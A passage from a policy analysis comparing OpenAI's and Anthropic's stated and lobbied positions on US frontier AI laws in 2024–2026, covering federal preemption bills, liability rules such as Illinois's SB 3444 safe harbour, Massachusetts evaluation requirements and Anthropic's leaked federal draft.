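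Lehane also said that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require the technical assessments in SB 813, because federal officials could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information. He supported California's version as long as there was no federal one. Kwon expressed the same preference for federal action in 2024, but OpenAI now drew the opposite conclusion from it, that California should act because there was no federal law.

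### Two federal proposals

The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, divides the affected state laws into those the draft would "federalize" (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) and those it would "preempt" (a California law on publishing summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated media). Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not make this distinction, and one clause would have overridden both groups.

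The results would have differed greatly, though. Developers would have had federal versions of most duties in the three safety laws, and state attorneys general could have helped enforce these federal duties. For watermarking, developers would have had only voluntary standards, and smaller developers would no longer have had to publish training data summaries. A single clause in the draft would therefore have preempted some state requirements with a federal replacement and others without one.

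The draft also left unclear which state laws it would preempt. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that many state laws do not separate a model's development from its use. A state could probably have kept a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public, but perhaps not one that made them train the underlying model differently.

The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction on 23 July, when they introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would override state laws on only three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, how outsiders audit them and which incidents they report. California's training data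 law would probably survive. States could also keep laws protecting minors, so SB 1119 looks safe.

But the sponsors dropped the three-year limit. States would have regained their powers after three years under the June draft unless Congress acted, while under the July bill they would regain them only if Congress passed another law. Trahan's office could accurately say that it had narrowed the preemption, since the July bill covered fewer subjects, but a state legislator thinking about 2030 might have preferred the June draft.

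The word "new" in the clause is also puzzling. The clause bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, and California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, is not new. The sponsors evidently disagree, since the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is aimed at.

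Khan's objection to the blueprint applies to this bill too. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, then on the sponsors' reading California could no longer enforce SB 53's disclosure rules from that day. The Commerce Department would have until 30 June to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish frameworks that met them and commission their first compliance audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, praised the bill but asked that state laws stay in force until "their federal replacements are ready". Its comment appears in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

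A one-year gap might do limited damage. Developers have already published frameworks to comply with SB 53, and most would probably leave them online. Even before the new rules were in place, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The main loss would be that for up to a year nobody could fine a large developer for ignoring its own framework.

Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill improved on the draft but still objected to the preemption. It also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. That omission might matter less in California, because SB 53's whistleblower protections seem to fall outside the three preempted subjects.

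In the Senate, Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a separate bill. Stan relayed a Reuters account of its terms, which came from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The bill would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. They had published no text, so it was impossible to tell how many state laws the bill would override.

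| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate draft (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically regulate model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | State AI laws; scope unpublished |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | Unpublished |
| Federal replacement | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed verifiers | Similar duties, with verifiers only for the very largest developers, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | Duty of care and power to block unsafe models; testing under negotiation |
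| Last recorded step | Sponsors reworked its frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act | Referred to two House committees on 23 July | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |

### What the companies said about them

OpenAI's blueprint came out two days before the Great American AI Act draft, and both would have put the same three state laws into federal law and then overridden them, so OpenAI could hardly object to the draft's treatment of those laws. In September, Lehane referred to "several serious frontier safety proposals" in Congress and said OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised the safety bar. He did not name a federal bill, probably deliberately, since he had just named four California bills. Trahan's office published ten reactions to the FRONTIER Act, none from an AI developer, but this is weak evidence about the companies' views because the office chose whom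 to quote.

Anthropic could not easily have opposed either House text just for preempting state laws, because it had accepted preemption by an adequate federal law since 2024, and a bill it was privately circulating in Congress by October 2026 would override some state laws. But it could consistently have objected to the one-year gap, since Amodei had criticized the moratorium for removing state rules with no national policy to fall back on.

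The Senate draft would test OpenAI more severely because it would override state laws, which OpenAI has wanted since 2024, but also give the government power to block releases, which OpenAI ruled out in June 2026. OpenAI should be willing to make that trade if it cares most about uniform rules. If it cares most about keeping the final decision on releases, it should prefer to keep complying with SB 53 and similar state laws, which mostly require disclosure. Lehane published his essay two days before Reuters reported the draft's terms, so his promise to support imperfect bills is not a response to them.

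Neither chamber has since moved closer to a decision. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described senators as divided in early September over how far their bill should go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had no agreement by the end of the month. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the November election. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

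### Did the request change, or the law around it?

OpenAI's request on state law looks like this over two years:

| Date | State laws to be set aside | Replacement | What states should do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | SB 1047, which OpenAI asked California not to pass | Federal rules, content unspecified | Leave frontier AI to Washington |
| March 2025 | Rules on frontier model security, and perhaps many others | A voluntary partnership | Blank |
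| June 2026 | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | Compulsory evaluation, audits and disclosure | Align with SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
| September 2026 | As in June | As in June, with added duties | Keep legislating until Congress acts |

The second column narrowed somewhat, while the third and fourth changed in substance. A federal law on OpenAI's 2026 terms would bind the company in ways that its 2025 proposal would not have. A search for only the word "preemption" would miss this change, because OpenAI wanted preemption in both years.

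The law changed as well. When OpenAI wrote to the White House in March 2025, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and neither California nor New York had a law like SB 53. OpenAI was asking for protection from duties that might never exist. By June 2026, those two states had such laws and Illinois was about to follow, while the Senate had rejected a proposal to override state laws that offered nothing in return. A company that cared only about having one set of rules would have good reason to accept binding federal duties, since it already had state duties and could no longer expect to escape both. OpenAI's new position could be the easiest remaining way to reach its old goal.

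This account explains the timing of OpenAI's proposal well without assuming that its leaders became more worried about AI, but it explains less about the proposal's content. Adopting SB 53 nationally would have been enough to get uniform rules, yet OpenAI also proposed mandatory CAISI evaluations, which none of the three state laws required. Either the company wanted the evaluations for their own sake, or it thought Congress would demand something extra in exchange for preemption.

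A stricter state law would help distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI has endorsed state laws based on disclosure and audits, which resemble what it wants from Congress. If California passed a bill that let the state block a dangerous model, OpenAI would have to choose between its call for states to "raise the bar" and its opposition to a government veto. Anthropic faced a milder version of that choice with SB 1047 and gave the bill qualified approval.

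## Did companies change what they want on liability?

OpenAI changed its position at least once. In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from many lawsuits over AI catastrophes, and in May it disavowed that protection. It has been much less clear about what it wants instead. Anthropic opposed the same bill, which fits what it told California legislators two years earlier.

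### What a liability rule has to settle

The main choice is between negligence and strict liability. Under *negligence*, a developer pays if it breaches its duty of care, meaning that it fails to take reasonable precautions, and someone is hurt as a result. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts have long applied strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. One argument for extending it to frontier AI is that victims can rarely find out what happened inside a company. Another is that a developer that pays for every accident has a reason to look for new precautions. The argument against is that developers would pay for harm they could not have prevented and might hold back useful models.

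A law also has to settle whether injured people can bring their own cases, through a *private right of action*, or whether only officials can enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, an Illinois safety law. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the law contains no private right of action, and the state's attorney general and emergency management agency enforce it.

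Another bill from the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), addresses who can be sued. It covers suits against developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A business that deploys someone else's system would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or caused the harm by deliberately misusing it.

Finally, lawmakers can make exceptions to liability. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most suits over what their users post, whether or not the sites meet safety standards. A safe harbour protects companies only if they meet certain conditions. For example, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, described in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, would give developers liability protection if they published model cards and model specifications, which describe what a model can do and how it is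 supposed to behave.

### Who pays after a chemical attack?

Suppose a company releases a frontier model. It has published a safety protocol and followed it, and it publishes a summary of its test results. But its testers skip a check that is common in the industry and not part of the protocol, so they miss an easy way to get around the model's refusals with prompts. A man then uses the model to make a chemical weapon. His attack kills or seriously injures 120 people and causes losses of $600 million, but he has only $1 million.

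Under an ordinary duty of care, the victims can sue the company as well as the attacker. They have to show that a reasonable developer would have run the check, that running it would have prevented the attack, and that such an attack was foreseeable enough to make the company liable for another person's crime. Prevention may be the hardest to prove, because the attacker might have got the same help elsewhere. If the victims prove all three, and the state lets them collect the full amount from either defendant, the company owes the remaining $599 million.

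The result is different under the conditional safe harbour in SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as the bill is formally called, protects a developer that publishes the required documents, follows its own protocol and does not cause the harm "intentionally or recklessly". The company was careless but didn't knowingly ignore a serious danger, so it owes nothing, and the victims bear the $599 million themselves, apart from any insurance or public compensation. Under full immunity, they would bear it even if the company's executives had known about the weakness and released the model anyway.

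| The company's conduct | Strict liability | Duty of care | SB 3444's safe harbour | Full immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took every reasonable precaution | Company pays | Victims bear the loss | Victims bear the loss | Victims bear the loss |
| Carelessly skipped a standard check | Company pays | Company pays | Victims bear the loss | Victims bear the loss |
| Knew of the danger and released anyway | Company pays | Company pays | Company pays | Victims bear the loss |

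Under SB 3444, if the company had promised the check in its protocol and then skipped it, it would lose its protection for not following the protocol. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise it to promise less. The bill requires only a "high-level summary" of the company's testing procedures and sets no minimum standard for the tests.

The safe harbour covers only "critical harm", which starts at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. If the attack had injured 90 people and done less than $1 billion in damage, ordinary law would have applied, and the company might have had to pay more than it would for the larger attack.

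### Altman rejected immunity but named no standard

At the May 2023 hearing, several senators regretted the protection that Section 230 had given social media companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Dick Durbin reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that developers like OpenAI should not have full immunity for harm caused by their products. Durbin asked what lawmakers could learn about AI from the history of Section 230. "I don't know yet exactly what the right answer here is," Altman said. He thought companies bore a lot of responsibility, but so did users and the businesses that build products on top of a model.

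Graham asked whether someone harmed by OpenAI's technology could sue the company under existing law. Altman said that was beyond his legal expertise. When Graham pressed him, Altman said there needed to be "clear responsibility by the companies" and that OpenAI was not claiming any protection like Section 230.

Senator Josh Hawley expected the industry to capture a licensing agency, so he proposed a simpler alternative, a federal private right of action that would allow class actions. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Altman asked whether people couldn't sue already. He then said that clearer laws about the technology and consumer protection would "definitely" be a good thing, but that did not amount to endorsing Hawley's proposal. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley replied that the threat of it is powerful in itself.

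IBM's Montgomery was more specific. She said her company had been publicly advocating a "reasonable care standard", and she agreed when the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, suggested that a duty of care fitted Hawley's private right of action. Altman had made a detailed request on licensing, which Montgomery had resisted, but he didn't name a liability standard. His answers rule out a Section 230 for AI but little else, so they are a poor baseline for measuring what OpenAI did later.

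### What companies disliked in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 gave companies a specific text to respond to. In its July 2024 letter to Wiener, Anthropic mainly objected that the state could seek large penalties from a developer with an inadequate safety plan even if nobody had been hurt. It argued that the field was too young for officials to know which precautions worked. It proposed holding companies responsible for catastrophes that actually happened, and considering the quality of a company's safety plan when judging whether it had taken reasonable care.

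Anthropic wanted the state to have less power before a disaster, but it accepted liability afterwards, on roughly the ordinary negligence standard. Under its proposal, the company in the chemical attack could not have escaped liability by pointing to a published protocol, because a court would have asked whether the protocol was any good. Legislators amended the bill in this direction in August 2024, replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a duty to take reasonable care.

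Meta, which releases models that anyone can modify, objected instead that developers would carry legal risk for what other people did with their models. In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI took no position on the liability provisions. Seven months later, it asked the White House for liability protections for companies that joined a federal testing programme.

### SB 3444 and OpenAI's retreat

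*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported OpenAI's support for SB 3444 on 10 April. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quoted a statement to *Wired* in which OpenAI said it supported the bill's approach because the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

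Anthropic came out against the bill within days. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration. Reckless developers would have remained liable, and so would careless ones whose models caused less than critical harm. The definition of critical harm also covers only harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or from conduct by a model that happens without meaningful human involvement and would be a crime if a person did it. If a hacker directed a model in an attack that did $2 billion of damage, the developer would apparently get no protection.

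Within those limits, though, the shield was strong. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that when a company does something highly dangerous, the law typically ignores its state of mind, and that victims would find it very hard to prove intent. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic was backing another bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

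In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published part of the testimony. Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it helped to coordinate safety rules across the country. She said the company had been "silent" on the safe harbour, and some people had taken that for support.

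The structure of the bill makes this explanation hard to accept. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires developers to publish a protocol and a transparency report only as a condition of the safe harbour, so a developer that published neither would lose that protection and nothing else. Without the safe harbour, almost nothing in the bill would have any legal effect, so a company's silence about it is harder to explain than silence about one clause in a long bill.

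There are other signs that the bill reflected what OpenAI wanted. Transformer reported that its sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". A developer with a similar protocol could also satisfy the bill by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. Lehane had proposed the same two alternatives to Newsom in August 2025. None of this proves that OpenAI drafted the safe harbour, but Niedermeyer's account is harder to believe because the company had asked for liability protection a year earlier.

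OpenAI's position changed, whatever it had originally intended. It endorsed SB 315, the successor to the bill Anthropic had supported, and said it would do all it could to get the bill enacted. OpenAI gave up little by then, since experts had told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page shows that the Senate sent that bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, the last action recorded.

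### One sentence in the blueprint

Less than three weeks after Niedermeyer's testimony, OpenAI wrote in its federal blueprint that developers should remain accountable when severe harm occurs and that the law should not give them "blanket safe harbors". The blueprint contains no detail on who could sue or what they would have to prove.

Khan considered liability the hardest part of the blueprint to pin down. She thought liability would give the other obligations consequences, and that by stating it as "a single principle" OpenAI had left the substance to Congress. The blueprint doesn't define "severe", so a legislator couldn't tell whether 120 casualties would qualify.

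The word "blanket" is less clear. Full immunity is clearly a blanket safe harbour, but SB 3444's version had conditions and an exception for recklessness, so a lawyer could argue that it was not. OpenAI had just rejected that safe harbour by name, so it probably meant the principle to rule out similar ones. But under the principle as written, the company could still support a safe harbour with somewhat stricter conditions, including the one it proposed in 2025 for participants in federal testing.

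Preemption might also limit liability without any safe harbour, because most American negligence law is state law. Depending on its wording, the preemption OpenAI wants could stop the victims of a chemical attack from suing. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for certain approved medical devices also blocked patients' negligence claims. OpenAI wants to keep developers accountable, which suggests that it doesn't want this result, but Congress would be wise to write an explicit exception for such suits.

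Six weeks later, OpenAI's list of priorities omitted liability. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements of a state safety law, and warned that adding more could lead to "policy creep". His summary of the federal blueprint covered testing, audits, incident reporting, security and whistleblowers, but left out the sentence on liability. He wanted federal testing to prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward".

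Preventing a catastrophe is better than compensating for it, and "primarily" leaves some room for lawsuits, but the threat of liability can also help with prevention. OpenAI wants developers to keep the final decision on releases even after a bad evaluation, and the prospect of a $599 million judgment is one of the few things that might make a developer hesitate.

### Federal drafts that would go further

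The September 2026 Senate draft would create a duty of care. As Stan described it, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The text had not been published, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach or only the government could. If only the government could sue, the duty would work more like a safety regulation than like the negligence rule in the worked case. In October, House Democrats drafted a bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

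The companies' earlier statements don't commit them to either proposal. OpenAI could support the Senate duty as a way to preserve accountability, or object that courts would be judging technical questions better left to CAISI. It could also oppose the House draft without contradicting its blueprint, because keeping existing lawsuits possible is different from making new ones easier. Anthropic's criticism of SB 3444 commits it to opposing similar shields, but not to supporting a new right to sue. Its 2024 letter on SB 1047 comes closer to endorsing a duty of care, but that letter concerned one state bill with its own definitions and penalties.

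### A preference for limits, then very little text

From March 2025 to April 2026, OpenAI took fairly consistent positions in favor of limiting liability. It asked for protection in return for cooperating with federal testers, then backed a bill that offered protection in return for publishing documents. Altman hadn't taken a firm position on liability in 2023, so this wasn't a reversal. OpenAI did reverse its position in May 2026, when it endorsed a different bill instead. The change was substantive because a developer that was careless but not reckless would be immune under the earlier bill but could be sued under the new one.

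Anthropic's two clearest statements on liability, from 2024 and 2026, are consistent. In both, the company wanted developers to remain answerable for catastrophes they cause. But the statements concern only two state bills, and Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House did not address liability.

There is too little text to tell what OpenAI now wants from a federal liability law. The open question, in the middle row of the table, is whether a developer should be liable if it publishes and follows its safety protocol but is still careless. Under SB 3444, it would not be. OpenAI has rejected that safe harbour, but its blueprint would allow Congress to write another with the same effect.

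## Do companies' lobbying and private drafts match their public proposals?

Companies' lobbying and private drafts match their public proposals only in part. In 2026 OpenAI said it supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill but lobbied against a different, more demanding check in the same bill. Anthropic gave congressional offices a draft law that would make dangerous models harder to block, and override state laws more broadly, than its June framework had suggested. Both companies can defend much of this as consistent with their published proposals, mainly because those proposals left so much open.

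### Cheap statements and costly acts

A company gives up almost nothing by publishing a blueprint for a law, so economists would call the blueprint *cheap talk*. If the law is unlikely to pass, a company that wants it and a company that only wants to look responsible can publish the same blueprint, and readers can't tell the two companies apart.

The expected cost of endorsing a bill can rise as the bill advances. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing law would cost a developer $500 million. While the law is only an idea, the developer's endorsement might raise its chance of passing from 1% to 1.2%, for an expected cost of $1 million, which is probably less than the good publicity is worth. In final negotiations, the same endorsement might raise the chance from 40% to 50%, for an expected cost of $50 million. A developer that secretly disliked the law might therefore endorse it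 early but would hesitate to do so in final negotiations.

Requests to edit a pending bill are also more specific than essays. When a company asks a committee to delete a clause, it shows which cell of the grid it wants to change.

It can still be hard to tell why a company wants an edit. Amodei made this point in a December 2026 reply to a critic on X, published in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had concluded in 2024 that Newsom would almost certainly veto California's SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral on it. Amodei drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. An outsider who saw only the amendments would have thought Anthropic was weakening a safety bill.

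What a company does after it gets the amendments it asked for is one sign of whether it wanted to fix the bill or kill it. Anthropic cautiously supported the amended SB 1047, and Amodei says he also phoned Newsom to repeat that support. A company trying to kill the bill would more likely have raised a new objection.

### What OpenAI's standard leaves out

OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that its policy views should be judged "by what we say and do publicly". This standard is fair up to a point, because a company can't easily answer rumours about private conversations, and people often say things in negotiations that they later drop.

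But the word "publicly" excludes much of the evidence that takes some sacrifice to produce. Companies often make their most specific requests in letters to legislative committees, comments to officials and draft text for congressional staff. The word also excludes silence, which is how OpenAI itself explained its position on the safe harbour in Illinois's SB 3444.

Private evidence is also biased, because outsiders mostly get it through leaks and requests for government records, which expose some companies more than others. A company whose draft leaks can look worse than a rival whose weaker draft stays secret.

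### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The best-known example of a gap between OpenAI's public and private positions comes from documents that TIME's Billy Perrigo obtained from the European Commission through a records request. His June 2023 article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, describes a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, when they were still negotiating the AI Act.

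Some officials wanted to treat general-purpose models as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high risk, and it gave their developers a shorter list of duties. OpenAI told TIME that it had commented at policymakers' request and that the law had changed a great deal since.

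OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT, so the contradiction Marcus saw between this lobbying and the testimony is less direct than it sounds. OpenAI also had a respectable argument. The Act sorted AI systems largely by what people used them for, and a general-purpose model has no single use.

The two positions also concerned different models. Altman wanted licences for future systems, while the EU proposal would have placed duties on a model that OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI tried to change which models the proposal covered. A company could sincerely want the licences and oppose the duties, so the lobbying is weak evidence that Altman was lying about licences, but fairly good evidence that his request was narrower than it sounded.

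Altman's public statements in the month of the hearing suggest the same. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said within days that the company had no plans to leave.

### Massachusetts: audits or evaluations?

Massachusetts offers a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied over the same text while legislators could still change it. In July 2026 the state Senate put rules for frontier developers into an economic development bill. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, describes two separate checks by outsiders:

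- A yearly compliance review would examine whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. Illinois already requires an audit much like this.
- An evaluation at least every 120 days would examine the dangers of the models themselves, whatever the developer's guidelines cover. Evaluators would look for potential catastrophes that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage.

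If a developer's guidelines overlook a way its model could help someone attack a water system, the developer could still follow them perfectly and pass the yearly review. An evaluator, however, would be expected to look for the danger itself. The public would see the findings, but the state could not use them to halt development. The rules would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and violations could bring fines of up to $3 million, according to 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026).

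OpenAI objected to the second check. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy work, compared Illinois's audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, and to the committee negotiating the final bill. It asked them to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. Doing so would keep the yearly review but remove the evaluations.

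On 9 September, a few days after that reporting, Lehane listed "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation under consideration in Massachusetts" among the measures OpenAI had supported. This is consistent with the August letters if "audits" means only the yearly review. In the same essay, he indirectly opposed the 120-day evaluations by stating a preference for federal technical assessments. But the evaluations made the bill unusual, and a reader who had heard of the bill because of them would probably have thought OpenAI was endorsing them.

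OpenAI opposed a state requirement to use qualified assessors three times a year, but its June blueprint asks Congress for similar assessments, so the company objects only to a state requiring them. It endorsed California's SB 813, which by Lehane's description would just set up a process for approving assessors.

One of Fowler's two reasons was that differences between states cause confusion. That argument is weaker here than usual, because the Massachusetts bill contains a yearly review similar to Illinois's. A developer could probably satisfy both states by doing the Illinois audit and adding the evaluations, which would be more work but not very confusing.

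The other was that frequent evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers lawmakers fear. An earlier version of the text, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, requires a developer to engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, and to have an evaluation at least every 120 days in any case. The clause does not require a developer to hold a release until the evaluator has finished. Evaluations could still delay releases indirectly, because staff who help evaluators can't spend that time preparing a launch, and a company might not want to release a model halfway through an evaluation.

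The title of The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* indicates that Google also opposed the proposal, but it is less clear which clause Google wanted to change.

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" and argued that the industry should not assess its own safety. The proposal's evaluations would be more frequent than the six-monthly risk reports in Anthropic's framework, so Anthropic was backing something stricter than it had asked for. It may still have wanted smaller edits, since 中财网 says both companies were lobbying over the final text.

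OpenAI risks more by supporting a live bill than by publishing a framework, but how much it risks here depends on whether the AI rules survive. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House passed its version without them and that six legislators have been negotiating since 30 July. The bill dies if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027. OpenAI would then avoid the evaluations without any legislator having to vote against them, but it would also lose the audits it supports.

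### The bill Anthropic gave to Congress

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. If that description is right, the draft would have overridden the Massachusetts evaluations that Anthropic had praised two months earlier.

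Anthropic presented the draft as its June framework put into legal language. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published a more ambitious plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The three texts differ considerably on the points that safety groups disputed.

| | June framework | Leaked draft | November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Independent; an agency could act if they were unqualified or had conflicts of interest | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the developer may pay them | Work inside the company with access like an employee's |
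| Blocking power | One possible approach; grounds include missing reports and poor access for evaluators | Commerce must prove a foreseeable, imminent catastrophe to a federal court | Government can block on safety grounds; a waiting period slows AI's role in building its successors |
| State laws | Stay unless Congress matches or exceeds the framework's rigour | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Federal rules serve mainly as a minimum |

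#### Evaluators

The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that the draft set no standards for who could be an evaluator and did not let Commerce set any. The House's FRONTIER Act would license evaluators.

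Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. A careful developer might still choose a demanding evaluator, for the sake of its reputation or to inform itself, but the developer that most needed scrutiny would have the strongest reason to choose a lenient one.

#### Blocking power

The draft would let Commerce ask a court to stop a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The danger would also have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said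 the bill made him "viscerally angry" and objected that it did not also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

The draft departed from the June framework by narrowing the grounds for going to court. It also required a judge's approval, but the June framework had already offered that as one way to restrain an agency. If a developer refused to let an evaluator examine its newest model, an agency under the June framework could have sought a ban on further releases for that reason alone. Under the draft, Commerce would have to prove an imminent catastrophe to stop the model, without the evidence the developer had withheld.

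Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that the government never does. He compared the court procedure to emergency orders on workplace safety. Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

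Cimino also defended the casualty and damage thresholds as California's own, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the two texts use them differently. In SB 53, a disclosure law, the threshold helps define the risks a company must plan for and report, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to prove that a model was about to cross it.

Amodei defended court review more generally in his December reply. He argued that agencies with unlimited power over releases often become lax because nobody makes them follow a disciplined process, while agencies that must justify themselves to a court tend to be more rigorous. He may be right, and a company that had recently clashed with the administration had good reason to care about the process. But this is an argument for having a judge, and it doesn't show why the judge should need proof of imminent catastrophe or why a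 developer's refusal to cooperate shouldn't be enough.

#### State laws

Anthropic promised the clearest change on preemption. Cimino told critics that the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He wanted the revision to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He said the draft already allowed state laws on whistleblowers and child protection, as well as liability under state common law.

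Imprecision could plausibly explain part of this. Hashim found the draft's preemption mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act's, except that Anthropic's text would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino's revision might not change that, because a state that can require a working off switch can't necessarily order a company to use it. Cimino also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that doesn't limit regulation somewhere, which suggests that Anthropic saw preemption partly as a way to win their votes.

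The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own condition for preemption. Anthropic said in June that state rules should remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's framework, Quartz reported. A bill with self-certified evaluators and fewer grounds for blocking a model is arguably less rigorous than that framework. Nat Purser of AVERI said a law overriding many state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

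#### Was the draft Anthropic's real position?

In the account carried by 凤凰网, Amodei says congressional offices asked to see the framework as legislation, and he told his team to go ahead to show that Anthropic was serious and not just posturing in public. He says the text was meant to be one part of a long process. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes, packaging it to look like a complete bill and making the preemption too broad. He also wrote that he had not read it, in contrast to SB 1047, on which he had spent weeks of his own time.

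The omissions partly support his account. Amodei's first essay on slowing AI development appeared while the team was still turning the framework into a bill, and Cimino said Anthropic was still working out whether those newer ideas could become law. Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, thought its rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act's, so the draft was not simply an attempt to avoid regulation.

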